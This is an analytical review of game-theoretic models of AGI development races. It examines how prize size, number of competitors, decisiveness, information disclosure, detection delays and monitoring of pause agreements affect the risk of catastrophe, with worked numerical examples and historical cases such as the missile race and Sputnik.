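In the 2013 model, adding one competitor can raise the risk about as much as doubling the prize. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, adding a third competitor raises the risk from 0% to 33% with no information, from 56% to 63% with private information, and from 42% to 53% with public information. If the prize doubles as well, with the winner keeping the gain, the three risks become 56%, 70% and 67%.

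*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms affects the race. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, they put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

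When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained in an account published by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

A larger prize could draw another firm into such a race. As an invented example, suppose that four firms are racing and a fifth must decide whether to join. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth -100 to every firm, including those that stayed out. The risk of catastrophe is 38% with four firms and 40% with five.

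- If the fifth firm stays out, it expects −38.
- If it joins, it wins a fifth of the races that don't end in catastrophe. That is worth 12, and the catastrophe risk costs it 40, so it expects −28 before paying to enter.

Suppose a fifth firm is deciding whether to join a race among four others. Joining would raise its expected payoff by 10 before the entry cost, so if entry costs 15, it stays out. If it learns that winning is worth 200, joining raises its expected payoff by 22, and it enters. Its expected payoff after the entry cost is still negative, at −31, but staying out would be worse. Its entry harms the four other firms and everyone else who bears the extra risk.

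How far this applies to publicity about AGI depends on where the entrants' resources come from. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms divide a fixed pool, but a government that enters the race would bring new money and perhaps new chips. Publicity might also lead investors to give existing firms more. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but they affect the risk of catastrophe in opposite directions below and above the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then put more into both speed and safety. New funding could therefore be much less dangerous if it goes to a few existing developers than if it creates new ones.

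In Polborn's earlier paper, the risk is highest with two competitors and falls as more enter. With π = 0.1, it falls from 6.7% with two competitors to 4.5% with five. This is because a small gain in strength is less likely to decide a contest with many rivals, while a disaster is just as bad for a competitor however many others it harms. In the 2026 paper, by contrast, splitting resources among more firms pushes each towards speed.

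Even in the earlier model, entry would not cancel the effect of a larger prize in this example. If π doubles to 0.2 and the number of competitors rises from two to five, the risk is 8.5%, still above the original 6.7%. The finding that entry lowers risk also requires that the most eager competitor values winning no more than it fears disaster. According to Polborn's formula, once π exceeds 1, going from two competitors to three raises the risk slightly. The competitors attracted by publicity may well be those who value the prize most. Since the most eager competitor sets the pace for everyone, one such entrant could raise the risk by more than the larger number of competitors lowers it.

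### How much of the race the prize explains

Gan tries to estimate how much the prize contributes. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning that prize but doesn't guarantee it. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are tied wins 55% of the time.

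In Gan's baseline, a racing lab delays by a month only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard (the total danger over the whole period) by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of these, 0.25 points arise because the lab prefers its payoff sooner, and 0.5 come from the hazard externality, since the lab counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds. The remaining 7.5 reflect the lab's better odds of winning the prize if it doesn't delay. A common rule that slows all three labs together needs to cut the hazard by only 0.25 points, because it leaves their positions unchanged.

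| Conditions | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of that reduction. But if the labs already count all the danger they add, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the 69 points. The contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects, so neither figure is the contest's true share. Averaging the two figures gives 65%.

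This result depends on assumed inputs and doesn't measure the behavior of real labs. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies are all judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios and forecasts. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability despite that risk, then calculates how strongly the prize would have to reward speed for them to do so. Impatience and the hazard externality can't fully explain such a fast race when delay would remove so much danger, so the contest for the prize has to account for the rest.

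The prize accounts for less of the gap when the assumed risk is lower. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, an average of 44%. If the risk were below about 11.8%, the other two forces alone would push labs past the assumed speed. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, but those estimates are of the risk in general, not the risk from a race at full speed.

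Gan's test of different prizes bears more directly on publicity. It keeps the reward for arriving early at the baseline setting and changes how much of the labs' combined stake goes only to the winner. The cases can be written in the same units as before, with 50 as the value of losing and 0 as the value of catastrophe:

| Value of winning (W) | Enmity (e) | Computing power spent on capability | Risk of catastrophe |
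|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 8.4% | 49% |
| 200 | 0.75 | 50% | 75% |
| 500 | 0.9 | 95% | 81% |

The first two rows have the same stakes as the doubled prize in the 2013 example, where the risk rose by 6 to 33 points, depending on what competitors knew. In this model, which has a different kind of race and a less certain winner, the risk rises by 26 points. The effect again levels off, this time because labs run out of computing power to move into capability research.

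In this model too, the effect of the news depends on how widely the benefits are shared. If the values of winning and losing both double, nothing changes. But if the value of winning rises to 200 and the value of losing rises to 150, a racing lab will accept a month's delay to reduce the hazard by about 2.3 points, whereas before the news it required 4.5. Gan's other results imply that the risk would then lie between 12% and 33%, down from 49%.

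Gan also finds that the risk rises as labs enter, from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Each new lab brings its own computing power, so this models a new government joining the race more closely than a fixed pool does. The figures assume that if all labs devote the same share to research, the industry's total danger doesn't depend on how many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger, each lab may slow down as the number of labs grows, but the overall risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

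In the model, a larger prize can have the unexpected benefit of making labs slow down when a rival does. If one of three labs commits to going slightly slower, the other two also slow down when the winner's extra reward is more than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up when it is less. The first lab's commitment improves their odds of winning, so with a very large prize they have less to gain by hurrying. This helps only if some lab is willing to slow down first, and a larger prize makes that less likely.

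All of these results depend on how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning. Gan finds that halving this advantage reduces the baseline risk from 75% to 49%. Halving the prize's share of the labs' combined stake has the same effect, because only the product of the two affects how hard labs race. If arriving early barely improved the odds, news of an enormous prize would do little to speed up the race.

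## Races in which a small lead does not settle the outcome

The effect of competitors learning about each other's capabilities also depends on how much a lead improves the odds of winning. The 2013 model leaves out luck, but in real research a team that is slightly behind may find the right idea first. According to the second view of information, the same knowledge could therefore be dangerous in one race and helpful in another. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the main case for this view, although their strongest result may not hold.

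### Adding luck to the model

Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose peer-reviewed article appeared online in November 2023, keep most of the 2013 rules but allow only two competitors, both of them states. They call a state's score, its capability minus its safety, its performance. If a state's performance is ahead by L, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−mL)),

where m is decisiveness and L is negative for the state that is behind. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the formula turns into the 2013 rule that the highest score always wins. A lead of 0.1 in performance wins 60% of the time at m = 4 and 88% of the time at m = 20.

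Decisiveness (m) depends on how well competitors understand how to build the technology. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the same work, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) expect m to be low if researchers must search through many ideas for an algorithm that works. They expect it to be high if known algorithms will work once run on enough computing power, because whoever has the most computing power is then likely to build the technology first.

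### A small lead at low and high decisiveness

Suppose that capabilities are public and the two competitors are exactly equal. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning rather than losing is worth es to it, as in the 2013 model, so the expected benefit is mεes/4. The cost is ε in the half of races it would have won anyway, or ε/2. The two are equal when

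s = 2/(em),

with a maximum of 1. In the 2013 model equal competitors drop all their precautions. Here they do so only in the limit, and once m falls to 2/e they take every precaution.

In the next example, one competitor has a capability lead of 0.1 and enmity is 0.9. These figures and those in the table below are calculated from the model's payoffs.

- At m = 4, the leader chooses a safety of 0.591 and the laggard 0.526. The leader has given up about two thirds of its lead in order to be safer, so it wins only 54% of the time. The risk of disaster is 44%.
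- At m = 20, the leader chooses 0.157 and the laggard 0.091. The leader again gives up about two thirds of its lead, but what remains now wins 66% of the time. The risk is 86%.

The lead is the same in both races. What has changed is the reward for cutting corners, and both competitors respond to it.

The risk also depends on how large the lead is:

| Lead in capability | Risk at m = 4 | Risk at m = 20 | Risk if the highest score always wins |
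|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 86% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 54% | 44% |
| 1 | 10% | 4% | 0% |

Luck makes close races much safer but very unequal races slightly more dangerous. With a lead of 1, the leader takes full precautions at every value of m in the table. The laggard doesn't, and at m = 4 it still wins 17% of the time with a safety of only 0.4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with m when competitors have no information or private information, unless the risk is already zero. For public information, they prove only that the risk is higher when m is extremely large than when it is close to zero. In their simulations, this risk climbs steeply until m is about 20 and then falls a little. The row for a lead of 0.5 suggests that this is because, beyond a certain point, more decisiveness mainly stops careless competitors who are behind from winning by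 luck.

### What this does to news about the prize

The formula for equal competitors contains only the product of enmity and decisiveness, so news of a larger prize matters most in races of moderate decisiveness. In the previous section, doubling the prize raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75 when the winner kept the whole gain. If decisiveness is low (m = 2), equal competitors take every precaution before and after news of that doubling. At m = 4, the news raises the risk from 0% to 33%. At m = 20, it raises the risk only from 80% to 87%, because the competitors were already taking few precautions.

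Publicity might also change what competitors believe about m. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat m as a fixed number that everyone knows, but they suggest studying races in which it varies or competitors disagree about it. They note that a state that expects its rival to see the race as highly decisive might cut corners even if it thinks luck will determine the outcome. An announcement that AGI needs only more computing power could therefore increase the danger even if it didn't change anyone's estimate of the prize.

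### Learning that rivals are close or far apart

As in the 2013 model, competitors that can see each other's capabilities take more care if they find they are far apart and less if they find they are close. The overall effect of disclosure depends on how often each case occurs and how strongly competitors react to it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that decisiveness, m, tips this balance. As m falls, laggards win more often, which adds risk because laggards are less careful. Cutting corners also does less to improve a competitor's chance of winning, which makes everyone more careful. They argue that this gain in caution is larger when capabilities are public. Near a tie, a competitor's chance of winning is very sensitive to small changes in performance, so a fall in m removes much of the temptation to cut corners. A competitor that can't see its rival's capabilities expects a wider gap, so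 the same fall in m has less effect on its decision.

They illustrate this with a capability range of µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. In their chart, public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6, and safer below that. The 2022 draft gives figures on either side of the crossing. At m = 4, the risk is 36% with private information and 31% with public information. At m = 7 it is 45% and 47%. (The draft prints an enmity of 0.2 beside these figures, but they match the 0.9 used in its chart.)

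They also find that, for any value of m, the risk with no information is no higher than with private information. By their formula, if competitors in this example know nobody's capability, they take full precautions until m reaches about 4.8. Even if the highest score always wins, the risk is only 20%.

### How firm is the reversal?

The example starts from a near tie between private and public information. If the highest score always wins, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49.5% with either one when µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. Public information is riskier by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so even a slight effect of luck could make private information riskier.

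For that limiting case, Emery-Xu and colleagues also print a general condition under which public information is the riskier of the two. It seems to contain a misprint, a cube where there should be a square. The 2013 formulas give

µ > [(1 + e)² + e²] / (3e),

provided that µ is at least 1 + e. With the cube, an enmity of 0.9 would require µ to be above 2.84, and their own example would fail the test. The slip does not affect their simulations.

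A more serious problem is in the solution to the race with private information, which requires the chance that a competitor of a given capability will win. The proof in the 2022 draft uses the chance that the competitor's capability, after adding luck, exceeds its rival's, and the formula in the published article has the same form. That would be correct if all competitors chose the same level of safety. But stronger competitors choose more safety, which shrinks their lead in performance and so their chance of winning. This doesn't matter when the highest score always wins, because the order of the scores alone decides the race, but when luck plays a part, the size of the lead also affects the chance of winning.

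Solving the race numerically from its stated payoffs, with chances of winning that depend on performance, gives a much lower risk for private information:

| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private, as published in the draft | Private, solved from the payoffs | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | about 22% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | about 38% | 47% |
| Highest score always wins | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

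In these figures, public information is about nine points riskier at both values of m, so the order does not reverse. Luck lowers the risk faster when competitors can't see each other, the opposite of what the article describes. These are rough solutions for one capability range and one level of enmity, so they don't show that a reversal never happens. But they do mean the best-known evidence for one may be a product of the shortcut.

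A weaker version of the second view still holds. Whether public information is safer than private information depends on the race, as the 2013 formulas already showed for low enmity and a small capability range. Decisiveness clearly affects how dangerous a race is, but it is much less clear that lowering it would make disclosure beneficial instead of harmful.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

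In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions matter. But a state that loses a race may still have run dangerous tests, and a company that comes second may still have built a powerful AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and loser's precautions, with weight γ on the winner's.

The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share grows. When competitors know nobody's capability, this happens only because each one benefits less from its own care. With µ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and the highest score always winning, the risk rises from 20% when only the winner matters to 56% when both count equally. When competitors know their own capability, the risk also rises because the loser is usually the weaker competitor, and weaker competitors tend to be less careful.

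In the 2022 draft, γ depends on how AGI arrives. If one developer suddenly finds the decisive algorithm while the others still have fairly harmless systems, the winner's precautions are nearly all that matter. If capabilities grow gradually, the losers will also have powerful systems by the end, so a result based only on the winner's precautions understates the danger.

One competitor's carelessness also makes its rival less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more about avoiding a disaster than autocracies do, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy.

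### Four historical races

To show their mechanism at work, Emery-Xu and colleagues describe four cases, one for each combination of private or public information and a small or large gap:

| Case | Information | Gap | Risk, as they rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American missile programme, 1950s | Private | Large | High |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |
| Space race after Sputnik | Public | Small | High |
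| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Private | Small | Low |

The missile race is the most detailed example. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States built missiles rapidly, and in 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret the US buildup as the behaviour of a competitor that believes it is weak and can't see how strong its rival is.

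The story supports the simpler lesson that overestimating a rival can speed up a race. In the model, competitors with private information know their own capability and the true distribution of rivals' possible capabilities, and nobody is misled. Also, if fear of being behind drove the missile programme, the programme should have slowed once the United States found that it was ahead ten to one, but by 1965 the country had more than 1,000 missiles.

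The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he made it urgent after the launch, and the first American satellite followed in January 1958. Here the news does seem to have sped up a close rival. But the table lists the same two states in the same month twice, once as far apart with private information and once as close together with public information. Emery-Xu and colleagues also concede in a note that the space race was probably less risky overall than many other technology races, although their table rates its risk as high.

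Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states without nuclear weapons have not tried to build them, including Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability. According to the model, they held back because they could see that they were too far behind to catch up. The article also mentions that treaty members receive civilian nuclear technology and that a state that tried to build a bomb would risk strong international retaliation. Either reason could be enough to explain the restraint without the model's mechanism.

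South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, completed its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that secrecy prevented a race because rivals didn't know how far behind they were. But they don't name any rival that was trying to beat South Africa to a bomb. The case shows that a hidden programme may avoid provoking others, but not that two active competitors would choose more safety because neither can see the other's progress.

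All four cases fit the table, but they do little to test the model. Each cell has only one case, so any other difference between the cases could explain the result. The evidence is also mostly about how many weapons a state built or how fast it moved, while the model is about how much safety competitors give up. A programme can grow quickly without becoming less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues fairly describe the cases as illustrations.

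The article's account of the atomic bomb comes closer to the model because it includes a decision about safety. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and American and British leaders were confident that a bomb could be built. Spending on the Manhattan Project then grew to 0.4% of American GDP by 1944, and the project went ahead with its first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This is consistent with a rise in decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have raised enmity at about the same time. The article also cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was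 clear that Germany would lose, which a race with Germany can't explain.

### When a laggard stops waiting

In the models so far in this section, each competitor chooses its level of safety once. Real competitors can also wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that must decide when to deploy a risky technology, and it reaches a different conclusion about close races.

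Each of the two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. In every period, each state has some chance of moving up a level and can deploy a version of the technology at or below its current level. A more advanced version is more likely to win, but a state that deploys the most advanced version it can build runs a larger risk of disaster than one that deploys a version one level lower. At level 3 the technology is completely safe and effective, so a state that expects to reach that level first benefits from waiting.

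A laggard may not have that option. In a simplified example, a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 5% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Otherwise nothing happens, and it loses later. On the scale used so far, winning is worth 1, losing is worth 1 − e and disaster is worth 0.

- At e = 0.5, waiting is worth 0.5. Deploying is worth 0.05 plus 85% of 0.5, or 0.475, so the laggard waits.
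- At e = 0.75, waiting is worth 0.25. Deploying is worth 0.05 plus 85% of 0.25, or about 0.263, so the laggard deploys.

In general, this laggard deploys when e times the chance that its attempt ends the race, in victory or disaster, exceeds the chance of disaster. In the earlier example, doubling the prize raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. Here, the same increase leads a state to accept a 10% chance of disaster for a 5% chance of victory.

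Enmity therefore determines whether a gap between competitors is dangerous. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard does nothing while it is behind. The risk rises if it catches up, because both states then have something worth deploying. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly effective, the laggard gambles while behind. If it catches up, it knows enough to deploy an equally effective version more safely and has a real chance of reaching level 3 first, so an even race is safer than an unequal one. At very low enmity, both states wait for the safe version, so neither an even nor an unequal race carries any risk.

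This differs from the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which capable rivals are most dangerous when neither is ahead. The results differ because extra capability in that model improves a state's odds of winning but does not reduce what it must sacrifice for a given level of precaution. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, knowledge also makes the same technology safer to use. Which model is closer to AGI depends on whether developers learn to control powerful systems largely by building them, or whether safety takes separate work that slows them down.

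Stafford and colleagues prove their result about gaps only for certain combinations of risks and rates of progress, but calculations show it across a wide range of other values. It still holds when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and similar patterns appear when no knowledge level is completely safe. Where the model has several equilibria, they consider only the one with the lowest risk, so real competitors that failed to coordinate could do worse.

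They also find that news about safety can backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states hold back their most advanced technology if deploying it carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If research lowers that risk to just under 17%, both deploy it whenever they can, and the overall chance of disaster goes up. Further improvements reduce the danger, because the states are already deploying the technology. At higher enmity, states are willing to deploy riskier technology to begin with, so safety research is more likely to help.

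Both states always see each other's knowledge level, so the model can't be used to compare private with public information. It does suggest how a laggard might respond if it could learn from the leader through openness about research or espionage. When enmity is high, a hopeless laggard gains a reason to take risks if it learns enough to become capable, but no longer has that reason if it draws level with the leader.

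## Races in which rivals can watch and answer each other

In most of the models so far, each competitor chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what its rivals choose. Being able to respond can change the outcome even if the payoffs stay the same. In the earlier example with e = 1 and a shortcut of s = 0.6, two equal competitors both take the shortcut and get 0.3 each, although they would get 0.5 each if both were careful.

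Now suppose that each competitor starts out careful and copies the other's shortcut if it notices in time. A competitor that notices does better by copying, since staying careful would leave it with 0. Taking the shortcut first is therefore worth 0.3 if the other notices in time, which happens with probability q, and 0.6 otherwise. When q is at least a third, this averages no more than the 0.5 from staying careful, so mutual caution becomes an equilibrium. Both taking the shortcut from the start also remains an equilibrium.

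The view that transparency lowers the danger depends on rivals responding to what they see each other do. Fudenberg and Koh model these responses in two papers, one about firms that stop for good and one about firms that can slow down and speed up again.

### When a firm stops

*Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) models two firms that develop a technology at the same steady speed. Either can stop at any time but can't start again. After stopping, a firm still earns profits from the technology it has built. Each firm's profits rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does.

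A disaster can end both firms' profits for good, but only while at least one of them is still advancing. During that time, the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives if it hasn't happened yet, depends only on the leading firm's technology.

Once a firm's rival has stopped, the firm can permanently raise its profits by some percentage by advancing a little further, but it risks losing them all while it advances. It should keep going as long as the growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard rate, and stop when the two are equal. The discount rate doesn't affect this comparison, because the gain and the possible loss are both fractions of the same stream of future profits.

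Suppose a firm's profits after t years of development are proportional to 1 + t, so they grow at a rate of 1/(1 + t). Let the hazard be 0.1 a year. After four years, profits are growing at a rate of 0.2 a year, twice the hazard, so the firm continues. After nine years, the growth rate has fallen to 0.1 a year, equal to the hazard, and the firm stops.

### Why instant observation caps the race

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither firm in any equilibrium develops the technology past the point where it would stop if its rival were frozen at the same level. In the example, that point is nine years.

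Suppose both firms reach the cap. If one stops, the other sees this and has only its own progress to consider, so it stops too. Each firm therefore knows it can end the race by stopping, so neither goes on. With more than two firms, the same reasoning works backwards from the last one still active. In some equilibria one firm stops early and the other continues for a while, but the leader never passes the cap.

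Stopping at the cap may still be dangerous. Over nine years at a hazard of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 59%. Firms that could bind themselves to a joint plan would stop sooner, because each would take into account how its progress hurts the other. For instance, if each firm's profits are also divided by the square root of 1 plus its rival's years of development, two firms with a joint plan would stop after four years, at a 33% risk of disaster. If they can only watch each other, both stop after nine.

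Only some kinds of news about the prize change the cap. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm's share of a market depends on its lead. Doubling the value of the whole market doesn't change the cap, because it doubles both what a firm can gain and what it can lose. But making the shares more sensitive to a lead raises the cap. With the numbers in one of their charts, raising that sensitivity by 50% moves the cap from 3.5 to 4.1 units of development and increases the risk of disaster on the way there from 78% to 88%. So even in a fully transparent race, publicity could do harm by persuading firms that a lead will determine who gets the market.

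### When news of a stop arrives late

A laboratory can't easily tell whether a rival has stopped training more capable models. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a random delay before each firm learns that the other has stopped. Until its rival finds out, a firm that stops first loses profits as the rival's lead grows, and the hazard continues.

If firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, stopping first isn't worth it against a rival that will race until it finds out. There is then an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. There are also equilibria in which both firms stop, so slow detection doesn't make disaster inevitable.

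The more firms would gain by stopping together, the slower they must be to notice a rival's stop before racing forever becomes an equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, development raises a firm's own profits by 50% a year and lowers its rival's by 25%. The hazard is 100% a year, so disaster arrives after one year on average, and the discount rate is 10%. Stopping together is worth 10 years of current profits, racing forever is worth 1.18 years, and stopping alone is worth 0.74 years if the rival never notices. Because the gain from stopping together is so large, a firm will stop first even if there is only a 1 in 16 chance that its rival notices before disaster. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 years.

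That example is extreme. If the hazard is 60% a year and the discount rate is 30%, the same formula gives a limit of 28 months, and a firm needs a 42% chance that its rival will notice in time.

Even when detection is faster than this limit, each firm would rather stop second, so it might continue past the cap, hoping its rival will stop first. But stopping second gains it only the lead it builds during the detection delay, while both firms lose by continuing. The average overshoot is therefore short when detection is fast, and it shrinks towards zero as the delay does.

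### Trust in a rival

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival crazy, but a firm that thought the danger was negligible would behave in the same way. They define trust as the probability that the rival is rational, and they find three zones:

- With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because stopping is too likely to go unanswered.
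- With medium trust, rational firms may all stop immediately or may never stop. Neither will stop first, so everything depends on whether both expect to stop at the same time.
- With high trust, stopping first is worth the risk. Two rational firms might still race forever, but the chance of this falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

In the example with a hazard of 100% a year, an average delay of two years puts the boundaries at about 9% and 17%. If trust is 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%.

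Faster detection makes it more attractive to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it can also undermine an understanding that both firms will stop on the same date, because each is tempted to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. Waiting for proof is dangerous if detection takes years, but if it takes months, waiting adds little danger and keeps a firm from being left behind by a rival that never stops. Both firms then have reason to wait for the other, so neither stops.

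This can make a moderate improvement in transparency disastrous. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the average delay is more than 28 months, the firms can coordinate on stopping immediately. If it is between about 7 and 28 months, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. Below about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the firms can stop early again.

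The effect occurs only within a limited range of trust, and that range depends on how dangerous the technology is:

| | Hazard 100% a year, discount rate 10% | Hazard 60% a year, discount rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Longest average delay at which a fully trusting firm would stop first | 15 years | 28 months |
| Minimum trust needed to avoid ruin when detection is instant | 5% | 27% |
| Trust levels at which faster detection can backfire | 7% to 12% | 57% to 70% |

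The first column uses Fudenberg and Koh's numbers. Their discount rate is below a minimum they state for this part of the model, but the payoffs are still finite. The second column applies their formulas to numbers that meet the condition. Comparing the two, the very low trust thresholds in their example seem to come from its very high hazard. If the danger only slightly outweighs the gain from advancing, firms need much more trust before they will stop, and partial transparency can backfire among firms that trust each other fairly well.

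These results also depend on the danger ending when both firms stop. If the most advanced system already built stayed dangerous, a firm would compare its profit growth with the growth of the hazard instead of the hazard's level. With a flat hazard of 0.1 a year, as in the nine-year example, firms would then never stop, because stopping would not make them safer. The cap also fails if firms can restart. The threat to resume could enforce an earlier stop, but it could also prolong the race past the cap.

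### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and restart in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written in September 2026 after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development. Each firm can choose any speed from zero to full speed and change it at any time. The hazard exists only while the leading firm is above the rising safety threshold described earlier, so a pause doesn't end the hazard until the threshold reaches that firm's level.

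Two firms that are level at the threshold can pace, meaning they advance exactly as fast as the threshold rises. If one firm is ahead, it may wait for the other to catch up and then continue alongside it. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, waiting would mean a long period of danger and lost growth, so the firms race instead. Firms may therefore be able to agree to pace early in a race but not later.

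In an invented example, full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 50% a year and lowers its rival's by 30%, and safety advances at half that speed. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, there are three cases.

- **Below 10% a year, the firms race.** When both go at full speed instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow 10 percentage points faster. This is worth more to them than the safety they give up, so pacing can't last.
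- **Between 10% and 25%, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium.** Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.
- **Above 25%, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium.** A leader that slows to the speed of the threshold gives up 25 percentage points of profit growth, but the danger it avoids is worth more, even if its rival never slows.

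The middle case is the coordination problem that the heads of AI companies describe. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead would lose only about 1.5% of its payoff by slowing down while its rival keeps racing, but that is enough to make it race.

Firms in the middle case can sustain pacing with the threat that if either stops pacing, both will race forever. The threat works only if each firm can see when the other stops. These firms care only about their own profits. If they also counted the harm a disaster would do to other people, they would be willing to pace at lower hazards.

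### Capabilities that rivals can't see

AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suppose that a firm's capabilities become visible to its rival, and start to generate profits and risk, only after a fixed lag. During the lag, a firm can pretend to pace while it races in secret. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close.

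Pacing is impossible at low hazards and possible at high ones, whatever the lag. At hazards in between, it is possible only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 40%, the longest workable lag is about 5.5 months at a hazard of 12% a year and 15 months at 15%. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so showing capabilities sooner can make pacing possible, but firms may still race.

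Learning that progress is worth more than firms had thought changes how much transparency is needed. The table shows the effect at a hazard of 12%. The figures follow from the paper's formulas.

| Effect of full-speed development on yearly profits | Hazard needed for pacing to be possible | Hazard above which unrestrained racing fails | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news: own +50%, rival's −30% | 10% | 25% | 5.5 months |
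| Gain at the rival's expense: own +60%, rival's −40% | 10% | 30% | 4 months |
| Gain without extra harm to the rival: own +60%, rival's −30% | 15% | 30% | None |

If the extra gain comes at the rival's expense, the firms can still pace, but they have to see each other's progress sooner. If it doesn't, pacing becomes impossible at this hazard, because both firms now prefer to race. In the 2013 model, news of a benefit that losers would share made the race safer, because losers there share in the winner's success. Here, both firms gain from progress itself and want more of it quickly. A report that AGI would enrich everyone could therefore make companies both less afraid of losing and more impatient.

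Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models. This would help sustain pacing only if rivals learned enough from the evaluator to know when to respond. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to outside auditing or evaluation. But as Gan points out, the accord doesn't require the results to be made public. Such audits could improve safety inside each company without its rivals learning whether it is still pacing.

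Even prompt detection may be too slow if a cheater can pull ahead quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the country behind secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so if it resumes after two years, it needs only 5.7 months. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond, and after 18.9 months in the baseline, that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start.

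The dates depend on values that Gan assumes for each country, but the more general problem is that a level of transparency sufficient when a pause begins may not be sufficient later. The calculation also counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. If so, some governments would refuse inspections that they could easily afford.

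### Publishing every finding

Transparency could cover laboratories' capability findings as well as their progress. As described earlier, Gan finds that if all laboratories publish these findings immediately, they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. They don't need to watch for cheating or threaten to respond to it, because publication removes the incentives to hurry.

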